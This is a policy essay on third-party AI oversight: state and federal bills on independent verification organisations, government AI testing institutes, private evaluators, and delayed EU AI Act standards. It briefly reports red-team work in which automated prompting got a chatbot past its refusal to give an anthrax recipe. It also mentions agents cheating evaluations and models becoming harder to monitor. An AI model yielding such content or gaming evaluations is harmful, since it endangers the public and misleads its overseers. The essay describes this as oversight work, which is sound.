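An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. This part of Hadfield and Clark's idea is almost unchanged. Private bodies, rather than the state, propose the tests, and the state decides whether each body is competent to run them.

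The state's grounds for that decision differ much more from the original. The agency must consider whether an IVO can assess risks and choose suitable metrics, has sufficiently expert staff, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses. Its procedures for ending a designation must cover departures from appropriate standards, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The list does not include outcomes from the systems the IVO assessed. If several of an IVO's clients had serious accidents, it could keep its designation unless the agency took the accidents as evidence of incompetence, whereas Hadfield and Clark would judge it by the accidents themselves.

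A company may pay the IVO that assesses it, at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This rules out the most direct way of buying approval, but a developer who dislikes one IVO's report can still hire another the following year.

The law expressly allows companies to develop, deploy and operate AI systems in California without an IVO audit. If somebody sues over harm done by a system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Falling short of a standard is not enough by itself to make a company liable. The agency must state on its website that it does not endorse any AI system. California's IVOs are therefore verifiers, and developers can treat their reports as advice.

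Starting 12 months after its designation, each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods, any changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence, and any changes to the information in its application. It does not have to report its findings about any AI system. If the agency uses all the time it has, the first reports cannot arrive before 2029, which is late given the supporters' concern about the speed of AI.

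The agency is to build on existing auditing standards as far as practicable, and to accept reports that companies obtained to meet similar requirements elsewhere. Accepting these reports could be useful, because at least one other state has made audits compulsory.

### Auditors without customers, and customers without auditors

SB 813's companion, AB 1405, became law on the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It sets up a state registry of AI auditors, and Transparency Coalition reports that nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit without registering. An IVO is in effect an auditor with an extra state designation. The agency estimated in 2025 that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

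California has defined who may audit AI developers before requiring them to be audited. Early drafts of its 2025 law on frontier AI and its law on companion chatbots required independent audits, but the final texts did not. In a 2025 letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber and several technology associations called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards, professional rules and resources. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who could carry them out.

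Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, creates demand for private auditors. It applies to developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire a third party every year to check its compliance. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. Duball and White (2026), in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*, described the annual audit as the first requirement of its kind.

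The Illinois auditors only compare a company's conduct with the statute and the company's own framework, so a developer that promises little will find it easy to comply. They must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but these are still limited for frontier AI. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026), a digital rights group, called it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

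Hadfield and Clark would have the same government set out who can sell regulatory services and require companies to buy them. So far California has only described the sellers, while Illinois requires companies to buy audits. The two states' laws could work together in practice, since a company that hires a California IVO for its Illinois audit may be able to use the same report in both states.

Other states are further behind. Connecticut included a pilot programme for up to five IVOs in SB 5, a broad law on AI and online safety. The bill passed both chambers on 1 May, according to the *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026), and Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* gives dates between October 2026 and January 2028 for its provisions. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing IVOs and recommend a law, which legislators could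 consider in early 2027. Ohio also has an IVO bill. TechNet, a trade association, complained that each state was working from different assumptions and that developers might face incompatible best practices. A regulator licensed by several governments, as Hadfield and Clark imagine, would avoid some of this, but only if the states approved the same regulators.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the U.S. House as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, would come considerably closer to a regulatory market than any of the state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. It followed a June discussion draft that also provided for licensed IVOs.

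The bill creates two private roles, auditor and verifier. A "large" frontier developer, with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years, must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with its own published safety framework. A "very large" one, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, must also hire a licensed IVO to judge whether that framework, and the company's governance, monitoring and safeguards, are good enough. A company that carefully followed a bad plan could therefore pass the audit but not the IVO's review.

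A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Each applicant submits a plan covering its metrics and methods, its procedure for prescribing corrections, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep its methods up to date as models change. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in the models the IVO assesses.

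The bill's required outcome is acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

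The outcome is therefore a balance between two quantities that nobody can yet measure. An IVO might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of an epidemic. The Under Secretary approves the IVO's method in advance, but the IVO still weighs the two in each case. Hadfield and Clark wanted governments to make such choices.

The rule on losing a licence is closer to the original because it is based on outcomes. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail to reach acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO shows that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame. This exception gives an IVO a good reason to report problems, but the developer chooses the IVO and may prefer one that gives fewer warnings. An IVO also loses its licence if changes in technology make its methods obsolete.

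Once hired, the IVO has a right to unredacted records, staff and systems, subject to reasonable security rules. Its assessments cover both the models the developer releases and those it uses only internally. The IVO must report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer cannot hold back a bad report. The developer then has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO has another seven to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. If new information undermines an earlier conclusion, the IVO must file a supplementary report within seven days.

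Enforcement stays with the government. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model by emergency order. In other cases, it may refer violations to the Attorney General, who can seek up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. After an ordinary report, the bill expressly requires the developer to explain what it has done or intends to do about the IVO's recommendations, and it leaves the Under Secretary to specify by regulation when corrective action becomes mandatory. An IVO thus has more influence than a California verifier, but it cannot give a developer a binding order or collect a fine.

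Fathom praised the bill for licensing "competing verification organizations" and for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work does not hold up. The bill allows competition but does little to secure it. The largest developers must hire an IVO within a year of the first licence to an IVO that has capacity for the work, so they could have only one to choose from at first. The bill orders the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, barriers to entry and their independence from the AI industry, but it does not adopt Hadfield and Clark's suggestions of capping market shares or making it easier to switch. It also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for wilful misconduct. This makes entry cheaper, but it means the main risk an IVO faces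 is losing its licence.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors and shows the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### The revision and its rivals

Trahan has since produced a revised version, which still relies on IVOs, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026). The revision sets no binding federal safety standards, creates a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and gives the government power to block dangerous models. Like its current rivals, it leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, had not formally joined the new version, though Trahan said they were still talking.

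Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses IVOs, but it would require approval before any advanced model is released, which would give the government the decisive power. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test their models directly. None of the three proposals is law.

The White House has acted on its own. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. Developers may therefore need these auditors before any federal licence for them exists.

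Clark's company, Anthropic, has also asked for an alternative to a regulatory market. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, and called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Models that failed to meet high safety standards would not reach the public. Under Anthropic's accompanying framework, independent evaluators would review each developer's risk report and publish their disagreements with it. The framework also suggests exploring licences for evaluators, and public or pooled funding so that no evaluator depends on one developer. These evaluators are verifiers, because they judge the risks for themselves and publish their conclusions.

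### How much of the original proposal remains

Every American measure lacks at least one of the four main features of a regulatory market: companies must buy regulatory services, government sets the outcomes, private regulators compete, and those regulators can impose penalties.

| Measure | Role of the private body | Must developers hire one? | Required outcome | Competition | Power over the developer |
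|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's proposal | Private regulator | Yes | Set by government | Government licenses several and keeps the market competitive | Binding requirements and fines |
| Ball's framework (2025) | Certifier | No | Prevention of harms that victims can sue over | Between private bodies, and with existing law | Can withdraw the certificate |
| SB 813, 2025 draft | Certifier | No | Acceptable mitigation of risk, judged from each applicant's plan | Possible | Can withdraw the certificate |
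| SB 813 as signed | Verifier | No | None | Possible | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor | Yes, every year | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | Developer chooses the auditor | Reports only |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Verifier, plus a separate auditor | Yes, for the largest developers | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Possible, with yearly reports on the market | Recommends corrections and refers violations |

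Illinois requires companies to buy audits, but this brings in no new test methods unless auditors choose to develop them. California lets private bodies use their own methods but doesn't guarantee them customers. The FRONTIER Act would combine compulsory purchase with freedom to choose methods, and would add a licence that depends partly on results. If it passed, IVOs could try out better methods and the government could compare them, which is most of what Hadfield and Clark want from private regulators.

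None of the enacted laws gives private bodies the power to penalise companies, and neither does H.R. 9925. This is probably because legislators can more easily give a private firm the job of measuring risk than the job of punishing companies. The schemes are less vulnerable to a lenient private regulator because the government keeps the final decision, but someone in government must then understand a contested technical report well enough to act on it.

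### The reasons lawmakers gave

The legislators spoke mostly about keeping up with the technology. McNerney wanted standards from independent experts "who can nimbly adapt to evolving technology". Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte as wanting a regulatory framework that "keeps pace without undermining American innovation". Supporters of SB 813 made the same argument. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, warned that technical requirements in a statute could be obsolete before they took effect, and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, said that the technology had outstripped public oversight.

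Other officials gave reasons that would support almost any AI law. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Newsom pointed to recent incidents and the need for safeguards when he signed the California bills. In Illinois, Pritzker said that states had to protect people because the federal government was unwilling to act.

In these debates, the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill unless it was amended, made the clearest statement that officials lack expertise. McNerney came close to saying this when he praised outside experts, but neither he nor Obernolte said in these statements that government could not hire specialists. Under the FRONTIER Act, expert panels would advise the Under Secretary on licences, which relies on government being able to find some specialists.

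H.R. 9925 also addresses the speed of AI development through its rules on test methods. Applicants must explain how their tests will keep up with new models, and an IVO with outdated methods loses its licence. The pacing problem is thus a real reason for these bills, and it supports letting test methods change without a new statute. A public agency with good staff and broad powers could also change its methods. The SAFE AI Act takes that route, which depends on the government recruiting enough evaluators to place inside the AI companies.

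## Who has the technical expertise, and whether governments can hire it

The argument for regulatory markets is that government lacks the expertise to regulate AI directly and cannot fix this by hiring or reorganising. Several governments have been trying to hire that expertise since 2023, so the claim can now be checked against their record.

"Expertise" here covers four things, and a government can have some without the others. Suppose officials suspect that a new model can break into company networks. First, they need to know enough about how developers build and train such models to ask sensible questions. Second, they need staff who can test the model, which is slow, skilled work. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that a model's performance depends heavily on the software around it, so testers have to experiment to find the setup that brings out its full ability. They then have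 to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to find out, for example, whether it failed only because a test question was faulty. Third, officials need access to the model, preferably before its release. Fourth, somebody needs the legal authority to act on the result.

In 2026 access to advanced AI models and responsibility for dealing with their risks were split between public bodies. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Britain's AI Security Institute got access and released its findings six days after the announcement, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. But the institute has no power to restrict a model. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency,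 which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access weeks later.

The US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models because it worried about their offensive cyber capabilities, The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* reports. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the dispute took the models offline. Its sources blamed personality clashes and a government struggling to catch up with the technology, which led to "a blunt instrument being hastily deployed instead of a scalpel". The department already housed the federal centre that tests AI models, so having testers in-house does not guarantee a good decision.

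### The British institute

Britain has the strongest public testing body, the AI Security Institute. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, after meeting the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind earlier that year. The government renamed it in February 2025 and put more weight on national security, as techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) records.

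The AI Security Institute has £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding. A May 2026 report in The Star put its total staff at roughly 100, while the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. By either count, it is large for this field. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to run OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

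Apart from senior leaders, the institute's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. This exceeds ordinary civil service pay scales, so the institute adds an allowance for technical talent. In its 2025 job advertisements, the top package consisted of £68,770 in salary and £76,230 in allowance. AI laboratories still pay far more, and many of the institute's staff gave up packages worth millions of dollars to do what some of them call a "tour of duty".

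Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the institute, had backed Anthropic early. He sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest, giving up any later gains. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it could expect a valuation of $900 billion.

A government that relies on specialists accepting a pay cut can recruit some excellent people, but it can't count on keeping them. People on a tour of duty eventually go home, and the institute then has to find others willing to accept the same terms. Hadfield and Clark have a point here, because a public body can't simply double its offer when specialists are scarce.

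The government's recruits have so far found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. In one test, a red team asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, the testers ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The same team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The institute passes such results to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

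The institute also measures what models can do without restrictions. One test is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish the attack much faster. A 2025 study found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions. According to *AI Security Institute*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, a December 2025 report found that AI systems were beating researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts do laboratory work they previously couldn't. A year later the institute reported that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

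The institute learns much less about training, because developers do not tell it how they train their models. IFP describes the same problem in Washington, where companies keep much of their knowledge about frontier models secret because they are competing with each other. Testing alone can support a rule about what a finished model must not do, but a rule about how developers may train a model requires information that only they have. The institute also shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, so the public benefits less from its expertise than its headcount suggests.

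### Whether public engineers innovate

Hadfield and Clark argue that engineers would invent little even if governments managed to hire them: "This is just not what the public sector is good at." In their view, governments do not take the financial and other risks that new technology requires. Hadfield and Clark want venture capital to fund several methods at once, and they expect some to fail.

The British institute's best-known invention is Inspect, a free, open-source framework for testing language models that it released in May 2024. The tester supplies a dataset of tasks, each with a correct answer or a condition for success. A component called a solver then takes the model through each task, for example by giving it a web browser or a command line and letting it work for many steps. A scorer marks the result by comparing text, running a program or asking a second model to grade it. Inspect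 records every step so that people can check why the model passed or failed. If a test involves hacking, the model works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can attack a practice target without affecting real systems.

Other testers can rerun the same evaluation on a new model with little extra work, which makes results easier to compare. METR, an independent American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already built its own regulatory technology, a testing platform called Vivaria. But Vivaria's documentation now recommends the government's platform, Inspect, to new users.

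This is hard to reconcile with the claim that public engineers do not innovate. The institute's algorithm for breaking safeguards is another counterexample, and so is some American work. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST's web page for the US testing centre, features the centre's research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. In November 2026 the centre was also seeking comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains by using an AI system.

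A weaker version of Hadfield and Clark's claim still holds. The institute says it built a "unique structure" inside government so that it could work like a start-up, which suggests that its founders also distrusted the normal structure. J.J. Allaire, who led much of the work on Inspect, had founded the software company RStudio, and few ministries can call on someone like him. Inspect also makes tests easier to build and run, but it doesn't determine what to test for. A budget in the hundreds of millions is generous by public standards, but it would cover far fewer failed projects than the billions that developers spend on making models more capable.

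On the other hand, the institute gave Inspect away, while a private regulator whose business depended on its tools would have had good reason to keep it secret. Public money can pay for tools that every evaluator needs but none would want to share. So there is a case for both public and private work on oversight technology, and little reason to assume that only private firms will do it.

### The American centre

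The United States also set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

At first the American institute also recruited well. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the Alignment Research Center, became its head of AI safety in 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the institute test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). By February 2025 it employed more than two dozen people in Washington and San Francisco, according to a press report republished by Awesome Capital (2025).

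Money explains much of the difference from Britain. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. The government's Technology Modernization Fund had lent it another $10 million, spread over 2025 and 2026, so IFP puts its working budget at about $15 million. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year, including benefits, offices and administration. At that rate, the whole budget would pay for about forty specialists and leave nothing for computing.

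IFP also estimated the centre's costs. A limited version that ran basic evaluations and wrote basic standards would cost $26 million a year, while one that could do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan would cost $84 million. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, but it prepared that request before Mythos appeared.

Members of both parties in Congress want to spend more. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act, proposed raising the centre's funding to $100 million, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported him. FedScoop reports that he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. That uncertainty is a reasonable argument against $100 million, but a weaker one for keeping funding near $10 million.

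Pay is a smaller obstacle to hiring than people often suppose. The main federal pay scale in Washington topped out at $195,200 in 2025, almost exactly what the British institute can pay. That salary is probably less attractive in the United States, where specialists have better-paid alternatives close by. But the federal government can use special authorities to pay senior scientists above the cap, and it can borrow staff from universities and other agencies. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites outsiders to join as guest researchers as well as employees.

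Politics has done more damage. Kelly left in February 2025, soon after the change of president. That month, AI safety advocates protested against reports that the administration was targeting NIST (Meyer, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, 2025). Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the "gutting of agencies" has since undermined trust in the administration's capacity to oversee AI.

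In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, for the director's job. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that the administration ousted Burns after four days (Khanna, 2026). MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that this happened after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Daily Signal instead reports that the department chose somebody else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining.

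Chris Fall, a former head of science at the Department of Energy, resigned as head of the US government's AI security centre in July after about three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reports that a Commerce official said the appointment was always temporary, and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director took over in the meantime. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) notes that the centre still had no permanent head in November.

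If the Washington Post's account is right, the government found a suitable, willing expert and rejected him because of where he had gained his expertise. This problem is general, because most people who understand frontier models learned about them at frontier developers. Britain dealt with Hogarth's conflict of interest by having him give up his investment. Excluding everyone who has worked at a leading laboratory would leave any regulator, public or private, with few good candidates. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to draw on the same people.

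The centre's independence has suffered too. In June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Khanna complained in August that it no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. By November ABC News was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether. This seems slightly too strong, because NIST still lists the draft guide on uplift and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

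The centre has little authority. It tests models under voluntary agreements, and a June 2026 executive order asks but does not require developers to submit new models for review (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The centre's official duties include guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but it also lacks statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The federal government has therefore largely chosen, or at least tolerated, its shortage of expertise.

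### The European Union's AI Office

The European Union began by giving regulators legal authority over AI developers. The European Commission created its AI Office in 2024 to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act allows the Commission to demand documents from a developer, obtain access to a model and evaluate it. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or take it off the market. Under the Act as passed, it could impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026.

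The EU AI Office has few staff for the powers it holds. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 people, but this figure included lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants. EU law fixes the pay scales, and the office advertised for its first technology specialists as contract agents, who work for limited terms. It has no obvious equivalent of the British allowance.

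The office has partly made up for this by bringing in outside experts. Hadfield and Clark describe how it led months of consultation on a code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can follow to show compliance until technical standards are ready. The independent experts who chaired the drafting groups included Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher who also sits on the British institute's advisory board. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the first to sign the code.

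The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This is an alternative to a regulatory market. Private testers provide the expertise, but they work for the government and have no obligations to the developer. The government still needs officials who can choose good testers and understand their reports.

### Private evaluators

The independent private bodies are much smaller than the British institute. They ought to be larger if governments lacked experts because the experts preferred to work for those bodies.

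METR is probably the best known. Beth Barnes, who had worked on alignment and evaluation at OpenAI, founded it as a spin-off from Christiano's Alignment Research Center. It had no more than a few dozen staff in 2025. Its money comes from donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme. METR has said that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them.

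Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, looks for deception and hidden goals in AI systems. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. It also began with philanthropic grants, and in 2025 it was about the same size as METR or smaller.

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on how outside audits of frontier developers should be done but does not carry out audits itself. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. Fortune reported at the time that it had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff for two years. The American centre is underfunded but still has more money than AVERI.

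Commercial firms generally have more money, but it is less clear how much they know about frontier models. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that examined Anthropic's systems for biological risks, had relevant specialists, and Deloitte bought it in April 2024. So a large professional firm can acquire such a team, but a government could also hire it by contract.

| Body | Staff | Money | Access to models | Power over developers |
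|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £360 million from government | By agreement | None |
| US centre at NIST | More than two dozen in early 2025 | About $15 million for 2026 | By voluntary agreement | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and economists | Public budget | Can demand it by law | Orders and fines |
| METR | A few dozen at most in 2025 | Donations | By agreement | None |
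| Apollo Research | A few dozen at most in 2025 | Grants at first | By agreement | None |
| AVERI | 14 planned | $7.5 million raised by January 2026 | Does not test models | None |

The best public body is at least as well staffed as any independent evaluator. Expertise is concentrated in the AI companies, and both public bodies and independent evaluators recruit from them. Irving, Leung, Christiano, Barnes, Burns and Brundage all worked at OpenAI before moving to government institutes, nonprofits or both. Christiano founded a private research group and then joined the government, the opposite of the route Hadfield and Clark have in mind.

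Private evaluators also depend on developers for access. A company that dislikes an evaluator's methods can decline to share its next model, or share it only a few days before release. Public institutes that work by agreement with developers have the same problem. A legislature can give public institutes a right of access, as the EU has done, and can do the same for licensed private bodies, as the FRONTIER Act would, so private bodies have no advantage in access.

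Hadfield and Clark could fairly reply that today's evaluators depend on donations, and that requiring developers to buy regulatory services would change this. Private regulators could then offer salaries much closer to those of the laboratories, which no civil service is likely to do. This is a serious argument, but it is a forecast. The advantage it predicts is higher pay, and a government willing to charge developers for testing could raise the same money.

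### Which governments the premises describe

Britain shows that a national government can build a team able to test frontier models. Frontier AI is the easiest case for such a team because it has so few developers. A hundred specialists can examine every leading model, but they could not examine the hiring software of ten thousand employers. A regulatory market helps most where there are too many companies for a public body to oversee, rather than at the frontier.

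Still, testing models is only part of regulating their developers. Britain's institute has no power to compel developers to cooperate, and it knows little about how models are trained. Expertise in training is scarce everywhere outside the companies. A law requiring developers to disclose more would help, and a private regulator would need the same information.

The supply of specialists also limits how many governments can copy Britain. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes. They cannot all hire a chief scientist who has led teams at the leading laboratories, and poorer countries have even less chance of doing so. This makes it attractive for poorer countries to license regulators that richer governments have already checked, as Hadfield and Clark suggest. They could also rely on the British institute's published results.

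Unlike all of these, California has to judge private assessors without a testing institute of its own, and the Chamber of Commerce's doubts about the expertise of a public commission seem justified. But the state could afford an institute. IFP estimated that a limited American centre would need $26 million a year, and California's annual budget exceeds $300 billion. Several of the leading developers have their headquarters there, so the specialists live nearby. Connecticut and Virginia are also considering independent verification organisations, but a separate laboratory would make little sense for either state, and the premise that government lacks the expertise holds for both.

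The shortage has different causes in different places. In Britain, pay makes it hard to keep people, and the government has decided not to give them regulatory powers. Small states and many small countries lack the specialists and have too little work to justify hiring a full team. In Washington, $84 million would not strain the federal budget and good people have agreed to serve, but steady political support has been missing.

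Private regulators would also be exposed to political pressure. A president cannot remove the head of a private company after four days, but the same government would license the private regulators, decide whether to enforce the duty to hire one, and choose the officials who judged their work. An administration that didn't want inconvenient findings about AI models could refuse to renew a licence. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that their scheme "cannot fix a lack of political will" to regulate the industry.

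## Whether private standard-setters and certifiers move faster than governments

Even a well-staffed agency with steady political support may be too slow for AI. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to know more than governments and act faster. Private bodies have written technical rules and certified products for more than a century, which gives us a long record to test this against.

Speed can mean the time from a request for a rule until companies have one they can follow, the time from the discovery that a rule is out of date until a better one applies, or the time from a company submitting its product until it gets a yes or no. A body can be fast by one of these measures and slow by another. For example, a regulator that tests a model within a week may be using rules from a decade ago.

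Governments write rules slowly. The US Government Accountability Office examined 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that agencies had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. Private groups can publish much faster when compliance is voluntary. Hadfield and Clark cite a count of 634 non-binding AI programmes, about 95 percent of them from 2015 to 2019. Most such documents were fairly abstract, and only a tenth of the programmes were standards. Agreement takes longer when a company could lose business over the wording.

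### Europe's missing standards

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write standards by April 2025 for the AI Act's high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, officials check each finished standard against the Act and, if it fits, cite it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a company following the standard complies with the matching parts of the Act. Without a standard, each company must work out for itself what the Act means by an "accurate" or "robust" system.

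In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC warned of significant delays to their work on the AI Act. In the month of the original deadline, they expected the work to run into 2026, as Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (2025). The European Commission set a new deadline in June 2025 because the subject was complex and novel. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new date as August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines.

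In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a small group of experts already active on the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well at the public enquiry, when national members vote and outsiders comment, the two bodies would skip the usual final vote and deal with the comments in the next edition. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), they had also stopped the committee from starting any AI standard that the Commission had not requested. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought the shortcuts could undermine consensus.

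The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The October date was almost 41 months after the Commission's request. The Act took about 38 months to go from proposal to law.

CEN and CENELEC wrote in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that EN 18286 "changes everything". The standard sets out how a provider should organise, control and document its work, so it is another example of the management-based regulation that Hadfield and Clark find inadequate.

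The standard on risk management ought to be more useful, but it is further behind. Drafting began in April 2024. According to a catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft was due to go to public enquiry in February 2025 but went in May 2026, and publication is now planned for 30 March 2027. The German standards body's notice for the same draft, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), explains that providers must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but that the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so companies will still have to set those levels themselves.

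### The Act waits for its standards

Most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators' reasons included the late standards and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities and certification arrangements that the Act requires.

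The Commission had proposed that the rules start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were ready. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Council and the Parliament both rejected this and insisted on fixed dates. They were right to be wary, since a private committee's pace would have helped to decide when a public law took effect.

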